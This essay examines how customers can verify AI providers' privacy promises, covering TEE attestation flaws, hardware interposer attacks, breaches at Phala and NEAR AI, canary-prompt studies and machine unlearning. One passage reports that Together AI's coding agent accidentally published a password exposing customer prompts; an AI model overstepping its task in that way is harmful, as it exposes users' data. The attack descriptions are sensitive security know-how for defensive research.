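Private Inference has a companion, Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across a customer's related conversations. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises that it receives only the category and severity of an alert and that its staff can't read the conversation. It makes an exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse, which it keeps for manual review. The post doesn't explain how a customer could verify these limits. An essay on such systems, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, rightly includes abuse monitoring among the things that users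 still have to trust, because a monitor has to read everything and then send something out, and a small code change could make it send a sentence of the conversation along with the category.

In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who works at OpenAI, lists attestation among the technologies that can guarantee how a system accesses data. Customers would want to inspect the monitor's code, but OpenAI has a good reason to hide it from people who want to evade detection. OpenAI could publish only the part that limits what leaves the TEE and keep the detection model secret, much as Meta releases its programs but not its weights. Customers could then use attestation to confirm that only a category and a severity get out, without learning what triggers an alert.

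## How attestation has failed in audits, laboratories and live services

A customer can rely on an attestation only if everything behind it works, including the chip's secret key, the measurement and the program that checks the report. Auditors, academic researchers and attackers have found failures in all of these. Companies have fixed many with software updates, but some come from the way processors encrypt memory, and no update can fix those.

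### Data outside the measurement

Before launching WhatsApp's Private Processing, Meta hired two security companies, Trail of Bits and NCC Group, to look for weaknesses. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity, from 12 weeks of work. Trail of Bits explains several in a later article, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*.

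One flaw in Meta's system was that it loaded configuration files after the processor had measured the software. A malicious Meta employee could have used a setting in one of these files to make the system load extra code, for example to copy every message to another server. The attestation would still have passed, because the measured software hadn't changed. Meta now allows only a limited set of characters in these settings and blocks settings known to be dangerous.

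Another flaw was in the tables that tell an operating system what hardware the machine contains. The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, supplies these tables, and the operator controls the hypervisor. A dishonest operator could have listed a fake device in them with permission to read protected memory, including users' messages. The start-up software now verifies the tables, so tampering with them changes the measurement.

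A customer could not have found either problem by comparing the server's fingerprint with the public log, because the fingerprint was correct. Finding them required someone to go through the code and list everything it loaded after the measurement. According to heise's *WhatsApp's AI writing help promises maximum data protection*, which compares the two audits, Trail of Bits also found that the system initially ran no security checks on its NVIDIA chips. Meta now describes the virtual machine's check of the GPU as part of the design, but it was missing then.

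### Old reports and false version numbers

When Trail of Bits examined the system, its attestation reports also contained no timestamp and no random number or other value from the phone. An attacker who broke into one protected machine once could have copied its report and encryption keys and used them to run a fake server anywhere. Every phone that connected to the fake server would have trusted it, and the copied report would never have expired. Each report now includes a value from the phone's own connection.

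WhatsApp checked that AMD's built-in software was recent, but it took the version number from the attestation report, which that same software produces. An attacker who had taken over an old version with a known vulnerability could have reported a newer number. The app now reads the version from the certificate that AMD signs for the chip's key, and rejects any version below a hard-coded minimum.

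### What WhatsApp users still have to trust

Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues Trail of Bits had found and partly fixed four. It chose not to address the other eight, all low-severity or informational, and the published report includes its reasons.

NCC Group's *Meta Whatsapp Message Summarization Service* (2025) describes a review that took 115 person-days in the first half of 2025. The news site heise counts 21 findings, including unnecessary network connections through which a compromised host could have moved data out of the protected machines. NCC Group and the second auditor both found that phones initially got the keys for hiding users' identities directly from Meta, which could have used them to single people out. But heise also credits each company alone with some serious findings, so a third team would probably have found more.

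CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks* reports that NCC Group found the system's privacy protections strong overall but warned of "critical dependencies". Users still have to trust that Meta doesn't collude with Fastly or Cloudflare, and that the parts whose source code Meta keeps private contain no backdoor. Both auditors urged Meta to make its builds fully reproducible. Trail of Bits says Meta has made progress but that full reproducibility remains difficult.

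Meta chose and paid these auditors, just as Facebook had chosen and paid PwC. But Meta's auditors tried to break the system instead of gathering support for management's assertions, and they found dozens of problems. Hired reviewers can evidently be useful if they get the code and a technical claim specific enough to test.

### Forging a report with software alone

WhatsApp's version check depends on old AMD software being unable to obtain the signing key of a newer version. AMD tries to guarantee this with repeated hashing. In simplified form, each chip has a root secret, and version *v* of the software receives

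seed(*v*) = the root secret, hashed 255 − *v* times.

Version 10 therefore receives the secret hashed 245 times, and version 11 receives it hashed 244 times. Version 11 can compute version 10's seed by hashing its own once more, but version 10 can't feasibly compute version 11's seed, because that would require reversing the hash. An attacker who controls version 10 therefore can't get version 11's key, and a phone that requires version 11 will reject the attacker's report.

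In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root secret from AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with this protection, without physical tools. They gained control of the chip's security processor through a flaw that AMD had briefly acknowledged in 2021, then exploited a missing protection in the part of the chip that stores the secret. AMD asked them to keep the first step confidential until 12 May 2026. The attack requires full control of the server's software, including the firmware that starts it, but AMD designed the protection to withstand an operator with that control.

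Whoever has a chip's root secret can sign a valid report for any software version, including future ones, so demanding the latest version no longer helps. Each chip has its own secret, so the theft affects only reports that name that chip. But an attacker needs only one such chip to deceive clients that accept any genuine AMD processor. A cautious client could reject the whole Milan generation or accept only chips on a list.

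Newer processors have had problems too. In November 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Mior, an attack that interferes with AMD's memory protection while it starts up. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the researchers copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, so the malicious machine's attestation reports described the harmless software. In other tests, they read and changed a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. They tried Mior on only one recent processor, and it requires control of the server's start-up firmware and a device such as a graphics card.

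AMD lists a firmware fix for Mior dated 12 August and planned to send server makers a further update in December. Unlike the Milan theft, this flaw can be fixed with an update, but only the operator can install it, so customers have to wait and then check the version.

### Attackers who can open the server

Other attacks require someone to open the machine and fit an interposer, a small board placed between the processor and its memory. Memory encryption is supposed to defeat these attacks by scrambling the data that passes through the board.

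Server processors encrypt the same data at the same place in memory the same way every time, so an observer who can't read the encrypted data directly can still recognise when it repeats. By recording how known values look when encrypted, the observer can build a dictionary and use it to look up secret ones. Intel's earlier protection for personal computers did not have this weakness, but it could cover only 512 megabytes of memory. Servers needed up to a terabyte, and the designers gave up some security to cover that much.

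| Attack | Cost of equipment | Type of memory | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Extracted an Intel attestation key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | About $50 | DDR4 | Got around memory protection on Intel and AMD servers |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | DDR5 (newer) | Extracted Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a program inside an AMD protected machine |
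| DDRop (2026) | Under $200 | DDR5 | Read and changed an Intel protected machine's memory and overwrote its measurement |

SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that WireTap used second-hand electronics, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that extracting the key took 45 minutes. The Hacker News' *$50 Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel* (2025) explains that Battering RAM uses a more active board, which behaves normally during the server's start-up checks and then redirects protected memory to places the attacker controls. DDRop discards some of the data on its way to memory, so the processor reads an old value as if it were current. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes it as the first active attack of this type on DDR5, the memory in today's cloud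 servers.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) has the most direct consequences for AI services. The researchers took an attestation key from an Intel server that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date, which let them sign any report on any computer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a forged report with nonsensical measurements that still passed at Intel's highest trust level. The TEE.fail team also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as its own, and ran a language model application that had no protection but passed both the CPU and GPU checks a customer would see.

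The team said such equipment cost about $170,000 in earlier work. It now costs under $1,000, which any serious attacker can afford, but the attacker still needs physical access to the server. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, suggests that maintenance staff or a government surveillance programme could get that access, and says the attack leaves no trace.

### Why the chip makers won't fix it

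AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for its product. Intel takes the same position in its *TEE.fail* (2025) and has told the researchers that an update can't change the memory encryption of existing processors.

This position makes sense for the customers the chip makers had in mind. A bank that rents servers from a large cloud company may worry about hackers, other tenants or an administrator working remotely, but it can reasonably rely on the company's locks and guards to stop people from physically tampering with the machines.

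Excluding physical access makes much less sense when the owner of the machine is the suspect. Suppose a provider offers attestations as evidence that its staff can't read prompts. That provider can open its servers whenever it likes. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) quotes Moore, who ran the canary study, as saying it was surprising that Intel and AMD would exclude physical access "when it's the entire point".

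The provider may need to open only one server, because a key from that server could sign reports for any number of unprotected ones. Outsiders might notice that their attestations all seemed to come from one processor, but only if they saved and compared them. Attestation on today's chips is therefore good evidence that a remote intruder has not tampered with the system, but rather weak evidence that a determined owner has not. A large company that did this would still take a considerable legal risk and would have to trust the staff involved to keep quiet.

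### Showing where a chip is

One partial remedy is to accept attestations only from particular chips. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp originally accepted any genuine AMD processor of the right type, so an attacker could have used one compromised somewhere else. Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised machines in outside logs. According to *New physical attacks*, Meta said its protections would stop someone using TEE.fail from impersonating its servers, but did not dispute that the attack could extract secrets from an AMD chip. The list also does not protect users from Meta itself, which chooses the machines on it and keeps the chips in its own buildings.

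*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to show that a protected machine is in a known data centre. Ordinary attestation shows a customer what code is running but not where. The method adds a second report from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that records what a computer loads as it starts. The cloud company certifies the TPM as part of its own equipment. The method checks that the measurements shared by the two reports match and that both reports come from the same physical machine. An operator who ran the protected machine in a garage could still get a valid report from the processor, but not a matching one from a TPM in, for example, Google's data centre.

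Customers then have to trust the cloud company not to tamper with its own servers. Rezabek and colleagues argue that it has no good reason to, since getting caught would damage its reputation and business far more than tampering could benefit it. That argument is convincing when a small AI provider rents machines from a large cloud company with no interest in the prompts. It does not work for a company that owns its data centres, such as Apple or Meta, because no independent host can vouch for the servers' location.

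The researchers built their prototype on Intel machines at Google, and AMD's processors don't yet provide all the measurements it needs. A government could also order the cloud company to cooperate, and a certificate of location would look the same afterwards.

### The November 2026 breaches

The first well-documented breaches of attested AI services did not involve interposers or stolen chip secrets. Phala and NEAR AI sell "private inference", in which a model runs inside a TEE and customers can check the code.

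Moore's planted data exposed Phala's problem. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the reseller had dropped three providers as a result of its investigations. Phala was apparently one of them, according to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026). The breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, so it lacked the TEE protection that should have stopped the attack. The attacker also had to get in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar cases in which Phala's live traffic passed through software left in bypass mode.

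The customer's software can fix this by refusing to send anything until it has checked an attestation for that specific connection, as WhatsApp's app does. Someone who buys access through an ordinary reseller can't do this, because the reseller makes the connection to the provider. That customer has to either rely on the reseller to check or use a service that keeps the prompt encrypted until it reaches the TEE.

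Phala had suffered a different breach five months earlier. Its *Security incident notice* (2026) says a flaw in Phala's management software let an attacker add a script to some customers' protected machines. The script ran before the customer's own program and may have read passwords and other secrets. Phala fixed the flaw and told those customers to replace the machines and the secrets.

An attacker got inside a running TEE at NEAR AI through a flaw in SGLang, a popular open-source program for running models, that let an outsider run code on the server. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder could have observed requests on that server on 8 November, including those in confidential mode. The intruder also downloaded account details of about 100 users and data from 18 AI agents on an older system without a TEE. NEAR AI says it found no sign that anyone had accessed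 stored private chats.

A customer who checked NEAR AI's attestation that day could have confirmed that the server had loaded the published software, but that software contained the vulnerability. According to Miller, the attacker combined two mistakes. NEAR AI had never set a password on SGLang's administrative functions, one of which could run code, and a bug in its own proxy let an outside request reach them. NEAR AI has since fixed SGLang on all its servers, and says it now examines the software inside and around the TEE as rigorously as the TEE itself.

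### What volunteer reviewers saw and missed

NEAR AI publishes its code so that outsiders can find such problems. One outsider, teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, had reviewed every software image NEAR AI released since July. It noted in August that the administrative functions required no password, and in September that only the proxy protected them from outside requests. But by its own account, it missed both steps of the attack, the function that could run code and the bug in the proxy.

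Reviewers of another service, Venice, did worse. Venice encrypts prompts so that only the protected machine can read them, and the machine encrypts its answer with a key that comes with the request. That key travels outside the encryption and Venice's server rewrites it every time, so an insider at Venice could substitute another key and read the answers. A researcher who writes as KTibow reported this flaw in November 2026. Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March had missed it, and Miller admits writing one of them.

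Miller knows of only one professional audit of this software, a 2025 review of a component that both NEAR AI and Phala use. Miller also knows of no bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders who report flaws) that covers private inference at these companies. Meta paid for two long audits and has run a bounty programme since 2011. Small providers may struggle to afford the same, although their whole business depends on the claim that customers don't need to trust them.

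Professional audits also go out of date. teemoon reviewed dozens of NEAR AI images in about four months, whereas Trail of Bits needed 12 weeks of work for one system. An auditor's approval of the July version would not have covered November's. Trail of Bits recommends that companies also run their own tests with malicious inputs and misbehaving components, which they can repeat for every release. Such tests could have caught many of the problems it found at WhatsApp. A bounty also covers new releases, but the reward has to be large enough to justify the work of finding flaws and to compete with what a criminal would pay for them.

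## Checking promises about user data

Most customers send their prompts to servers that offer no attestation, so they can't see what happens to the text. A provider may make four separate promises about it: not to train models on it, not to keep it, not to let staff read it, and to delete it when the user asks.

A provider can keep one promise about user data and break another. It might store every prompt for 30 days to look for abuse but never train on them, or it might train on conversations that no employee opens. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported from leaked documents that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts, some containing sensitive personal information, to improve OpenAI's models. This doesn't necessarily break a promise, because OpenAI may train on chats from personal accounts unless the user opts out. But a user who agreed to training may not have expected a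 person to read their chats.

| Promise | What could refute it | What could support it |
|---|---|---|
| No training | A model knows something that appeared only in one customer's prompts | A complete list of the training data, fixed in advance, that an auditor can search |
| No storage | Somebody uses the text long after the provider answered | Attested code that has no way to save the text, plus an inspection of backups |
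| No reading by staff | An employee acts on the text, or a leak reveals the access | Access logs that staff can't edit, covering every copy |
| Deletion on request | Deleted text turns up in a breach, a data export or a model's answers | An inspection of every system that held a copy, including models trained on it |

Customers can look for the evidence in the middle column themselves, but they need the provider's help for almost everything in the last column. Even an honest provider may be unable to keep the fourth promise, because a court can order it to preserve chats that users have deleted.

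### Two million prompts with fake secrets

A canary is a unique piece of planted data whose reappearance or use shows where the data went. One good canary is a key to an AWS cloud account. The tester opens an empty account, turns on logging, creates a working key and puts it in a single prompt. The secret part of the key has 40 random characters, so nobody can guess it. If someone tries the key, they or their software must have got it from that prompt or a copy of it.

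HD Moore, chief research officer of the security company Dragos, used such keys in the study that exposed Phala. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt also contained unique web links that would reveal the address of any system that opened them.

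A reseller may pass a prompt through several companies. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes how a team traced where each prompt went. The team sent slightly broken requests, and each router added its own wrapping to the error message that came back, which revealed the route. The team traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system it couldn't identify.

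The team found attackers stealing data from three hosting providers, none of which knew about the thefts. In the largest theft, in late October, the attackers took every request that the team sent to one provider during a few short windows. Those requests contained about 200 AWS keys, and the attackers tried some of them within hours. Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos thinks the attackers were copying requests as they arrived.

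At the other two providers, some of the stolen requests carried a zero-retention flag. The providers may still have kept their promise to delete those requests, since a thief who copies a prompt as it arrives can keep it even if the provider deletes its own copy a second later.

Other leaks happened without a break-in. On an open marketplace that sends each request to the cheapest seller, some sellers recorded the prompts they handled. KBY Technologies describes one person on a home connection in France who took passwords from two prompts and tried by hand to log in to the researchers' servers with them.

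The best evidence of a broken privacy promise concerns a Chinese AI lab that Dragos didn't name. The lab's systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection. The same thing happened with prompts sent to American companies that resell the lab's models. In one case, somebody posted a secret link in a workplace chat 24 days after the team had sent it, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Somebody must have kept the full link, because Dragos had told the provider only its first eight characters.

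On 24 November, the Chinese lab MiniMax published an explanation that fits much of this. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax has turned this off on the routes it has confirmed, and says it found no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties. Scanning links for malware is a normal security measure, and the people in the chat may have been investigating Dragos's report. But links can also be confidential, and storing one from a zero-retention request still counts as retaining user data.

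### What a hit shows about who leaked

OpenRouter dropped three providers and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. It notified customers who might be affected and is adapting Moore's method to run its own checks continuously. Besides Phala, the dropped providers were apparently Atlas Cloud and GMI Cloud, according to Miller. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has confirmed the names or said whether these are the same three providers in which Dragos found attackers.

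If someone uses a secret key that testers planted in a prompt, that proves the key leaked but not who leaked it. When a prompt passes through a reseller, a hidden forwarding service and a host, any of them could have leaked the key. Testers can narrow this down by sending different keys by different routes. Suppose they send 50 keys straight to a host and 50 to the same host through a reseller. If attackers use only keys from the second group, the likely source is the reseller or a service between it and the host.

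Finding out how user data leaked usually requires someone inside the company. Together AI, a large American host, announced in *Security event* that some customers' prompts from June and July 2026 had leaked. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports that the company had saved samples of prompts for software testing, and that one of its AI coding agents then accidentally published a password to the collection. The stolen data included five decoy credentials planted by researchers. An outsider who saw someone use those credentials might have wrongly guessed that a hacker was inside the servers that run the models.

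Seeing no hits is much weaker evidence. Suppose a provider secretly keeps every prompt, but there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that anyone ever tries a given key. A tester who plants 1,000 keys would still see no hits about 37% of the time. An employee who reads a prompt but never tries the key also produces no hit.

Some companies want to use canaries to learn when their own files end up in an AI service. Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026) hide identifiers in realistic documents for this purpose. Hussein and Samy (2026), in *Husn Canaries*, propose that companies register distinctive patterns in their source code with a central service. Participating AI providers would check requests with the service, which would alert the company to any match. This could catch a thief who pastes stolen code into a chatbot, but not a dishonest provider, who could leave requests unchecked.

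### Was the text in the training data?

Fake passwords are of little use for detecting training, because a model can learn a password without anyone trying to log in with it. Researchers instead use membership inference, which tests whether a given text was in a model's training data. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on, so in the simplest version, the tester calculates the text's average surprisal and flags the text if that average is unusually low.

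It is hard to say what counts as suspiciously low. A legal contract may be very predictable to a model trained on thousands of similar ones, even if it never saw that one. To measure the false alarm rate, the tester would need plenty of texts that closely resemble the suspect text and that the model certainly never saw, which outsiders rarely have. Many studies used texts published after the model finished training, but those differ in other ways, such as mentioning newer events. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* that simple classifiers that never used the model, and so could rely only on such differences, did better than the published tests on the same data.

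In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried to tell texts a model had trained on from more similar texts it had not. In most cases, their tests barely beat guessing on models of up to 12 billion weights. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that a sound estimate of the false alarm rate requires knowing how the same model would behave if it had trained on everything except the suspect text. Outsiders cannot find this out because they cannot train that model.

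A developer could train many comparison models to test whether a text was in the training data, though even that may not help much. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) did this with models of up to a billion weights in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. In practical settings, their test scored a text from the training data higher than one from outside it less than 70% of the time.

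### Randomised canaries

A customer can avoid this problem by planting evidence in advance. Suppose a novelist draws a number at random from 000 to 999, adds the sentence "The locker code was 417" to an unpublished manuscript, and uploads the manuscript to a chatbot. When the provider releases its next model, the novelist ranks all 1,000 possible versions of the sentence by the probability the model gives each one.

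If the model wasn't trained on the manuscript, 417 is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. The model may well assign higher probabilities to some numbers, such as 123, but the novelist's draw didn't depend on those probabilities. The planted number therefore has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. This gives the novelist the exact false alarm rate without needing a second model or a collection of similar manuscripts.

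Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019) introduced a measure of this in *The Secret Sharer*, called exposure:

exposure = log₂|*R*| − log₂(rank),

where |*R*| is the number of equally likely strings. With 1,000 strings, first place gives an exposure of about 10, tenth place about 6.6, and 500th place exactly 1. Rearranging the formula gives

2^(−exposure) = rank / |*R*|,

which is the probability that a model without the canary would rank it at least that high.

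Several canaries can reveal much fainter traces than one can. Suppose the novelist plants 20, each drawn independently. By chance, about two should rank in the top tenth of their lists. The probability that eight or more would do so by chance is about one in 2,400, so eight would be evidence of a trace even if none ranked first.

The novelist also has to prove that 417 was the planted number. Otherwise anyone could look at a model's ranking and claim to have planted whichever number came first. The novelist can prove it by publishing a commitment to the number before uploading the manuscript. The manuscript must also not go anywhere else, or the provider could have got it from another source, such as a publisher's leaked copy. And if 1,000 customers each run this test on an honest provider's model, on average one of them will see their number rank first by chance.

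The method's main weakness is that models often don't memorise something they have seen only once. In *Proving Membership in LLM Pretraining Data via Data Watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) looked for random strings that were already in the training data of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, and could reliably detect only those that occurred at least 90 times. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) planted made-up sentences in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion weights. They couldn't detect medium-length sentences repeated 100 times, and had only moderate success with long ones repeated 1,000 times. Developers routinely remove duplicates before training, so sending the same canary repeatedly may not help a customer.

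Canaries are easier to detect when they use tokens that appear nowhere else in the training data. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) detected 49.6% of such canaries in a model with half a billion weights, compared with 4.2% for earlier designs, at a false alarm rate of 1%. But they tested this in fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a small dataset, and a customer typing ordinary text may have no way to enter such tokens.

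Ranking also requires the model's probability for each version of the sentence, which providers of closed models usually don't disclose. The novelist could instead type "The locker code was" and see whether the model completes the sentence with 417 on the first try. A model that never saw the manuscript would again have a one in 1,000 chance of doing so.

### OpenAI's proof and the mathematicians' drafts

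On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, by proving that solutions to the equations describing fluid motion can break down in finite time in three dimensions. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, had been working on closely related questions. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that mathematicians working on such results had used OpenAI's Codex for months, including on unpublished drafts.

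Buckmaster asked publicly whether OpenAI had learned of a promising direction from their work, and whether private Codex material had played a part. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports the company's reply. OpenAI said it began the effort on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that two of the Millennium problems had been solved, and used roughly 10,000 agents. It said it had not accessed the two researchers' specific data during the effort. It considered an indirect connection unlikely, but said it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the two approaches appeared to be different.

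Nobody has published evidence that OpenAI trained the model on the private drafts. The earlier work could have influenced OpenAI's in at least three ways, which involve different promises. An employee could have read the drafts, which OpenAI denies. The model could have been trained on something derived from them, which OpenAI considers unlikely. Or OpenAI's researchers could have picked up a useful hint from rumours, which would not break any promise about user data. Even a rumour that someone has solved a problem is useful, because it suggests that the problem is worth spending millions of dollars of computing on.

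Outsiders could compare the two proofs. If the proofs use different methods, copying is less likely, though a draft could still have helped by showing which approaches fail. The mathematicians could check whether their accounts allowed training on their data, but they couldn't test the model for traces of their drafts because OpenAI hadn't released it.

Access logs for the two accounts, protected against later editing, would have shown whether staff read the drafts. The instructions that people gave the 10,000 agents would have shown whether anyone steered them in a particular direction. To answer the question about training, OpenAI would have needed a record linking each piece of training data to its source. De-identification, which protects users' privacy, is supposed to remove that link, so OpenAI itself may have been unable to answer the question. Its admission that it could not rule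 out a connection was more credible than a flat denial would have been.

Three days after the announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest awards in mathematics, signed an open letter criticising AI labs for putting competitive speed ahead of verification and attribution, according to *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026).

### Anthropic's enzyme system and the Copenhagen team

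Anthropic faced a similar complaint the same month. It had announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, calling the discovery "essentially the same finding" as the Copenhagen team's unpublished work, which the team had shared with Claude.

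Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that Anthropic said Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that the company's biology team cannot access them.

If both statements are true, they rule out the most direct routes from the Copenhagen team's chats to the discovery. They don't address Mestre's explanation, because people can guide a search using what they know from colleagues, conferences or published papers. Two groups that search similar databases for similar enzymes may also find the same thing independently, as often happens in science.

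Biologists can compare the two findings once both are public, but similarity alone won't show where Anthropic's came from. Rerunning the search with the same model wouldn't show this either, since a model that had learned from the Copenhagen team's work would presumably succeed again. The agents' complete instructions and search logs would show how much human guidance they had.

Dated commitments would be more useful. If Anthropic had published a commitment to the model's weights before the Copenhagen team first shared its work, the commitment would have shown that the model could not have learned from that work. OpenAI could have answered part of Buckmaster's question in the same way. Publishing a dated commitment takes almost no effort, but the developer has to do it before the dispute starts. The commitment also wouldn't show what material somebody gave the agents during the search.

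### Why a clean test doesn't prove that data went unused

A provider can train a model on a conversation without the model learning the canary, the unique text a tester planted there. The provider might first have another model rewrite the conversation or extract only the problem and its solution. If the canary were a locker code in a manuscript, this could remove the code but keep the plot. Many privacy filters also remove passwords and long random strings before training, so they would delete the canary and keep the text around it. An idea such as a proof strategy is especially hard to trace because it has no fixed wording.

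The test also covers only the model the customer can query. The provider may have used the data to train an internal model or an abuse classifier, or staff may have read it and changed their research plans. If the provider has kept the data, it can still train on it later.

Even if a customer tests the right model, a clean result should change their mind only modestly. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 20% chance that a provider trained on their data, and runs a test that would catch this half the time. A clean result lowers the chance to about 11%.

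### Deleting data from a trained model

Deletion is harder to verify once a model has learned from the data, because no particular part of the weights corresponds to one person's chats. The certain way to remove the chats is to retrain the model from scratch without them, which is far too expensive to do for each request. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) proposed splitting the training data among several smaller models, so that a deletion requires retraining only one. But a large language model normally learns from all its data together. The FTC avoided the problem in the Everalbum case by ordering the company to destroy the models.

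Methods that need less computation adjust the finished weights until the model stops producing the unwanted text, but they may only hide it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested several such methods in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. With methods designed to preserve the model's general abilities, the model retained an average of 21% of the knowledge it was supposed to forget. After they quantized the model to 4 bits, the figure rose to 83%. A model could therefore pass a deletion test and then recover the deleted material when the provider quantizes the model for everyday use.

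A verifier can't tell whether a model was trained on a user's data by inspecting its weights. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2022) shows that training with and without a given piece of data can produce the same weights, and concludes that an auditor has to check the process that produced the model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes one way to do this. The developer gives the verifier the training data and copies of the model saved during training, and the verifier reruns parts of the training to check that the results match the saved copies. But this exposes the training data to the verifier, including data from users who didn't ask for an audit.

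A canary can at least catch a provider that did nothing about a deletion request. If the planted string ranked first before the request and still ranks first afterwards, the model has kept it. If its rank falls to the middle, the provider may have removed all of the user's text or only the string.

A narrower promise, to leave deleted conversations out of every future training run, would be easier to check. The provider could commit to the list of training data before each run, and an auditor could search it for conversations that users had asked to delete. The auditor would need fingerprints of those conversations, so the provider would have to keep a small record of what it had deleted.

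## Checking whether a person or a machine did the work

Companies also make false claims about whether a person or a machine does the work. Some start-ups pass off manual work as AI, because investors pay more for software companies that can grow without hiring. The law often requires a person to decide, so an insurer or employer may say that a person makes each decision when staff only approve what a computer has chosen. Checking which model a provider runs doesn't test either claim, because contractors could still be doing the actual work, or nobody could be reading the model's recommendations.

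### People doing the machine's work

Nate, a New York start-up, offered an app that was supposed to let users buy anything from any online shop with a single tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed the purchases. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleged in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (April 2025) that the app's automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre placed the orders.

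The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, sued Saniger at the same time. According to its complaint (SEC, 2025), an investor asked Saniger in February 2020 how often a human had to get involved, and he replied that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time. In June 2021, an employee messaged him that the automation rate was "essentially zero". Nate began to automate a significant share of orders only that autumn, with simple bots of the kind Saniger had disparaged to investors.

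One investor tested the app before putting in $4 million. An employee bought something and the purchase went through, but it would have done so whether software or a person had placed the order. According to the SEC, Nate also kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of investors' email addresses so that staff could rush those orders through by hand. An investor would have learned more by ordering from an email address unknown to Nate and timing the order, since Saniger had told another investor that orders took ten seconds on average.

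Most of Nate's employees couldn't have exposed the scheme, because Saniger restricted access to the dashboard that showed the automation rate and called the figures a trade secret. *Founder who used Filipino workers instead of AI to run app charged* (Combs, 2025) reports that Saniger came under scrutiny after a natural disaster struck the Philippines. If a service slows down when a disaster strikes a particular country, it probably has workers there, or at least servers. Nate closed in January 2023, some months after the news site The Information questioned its use of AI.

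These are still allegations, and Saniger has pleaded not guilty. In June 2026, the law firm Quinn Emanuel described the case in *The First Real Test* as the first over false statements about AI to head for trial instead of a settlement.

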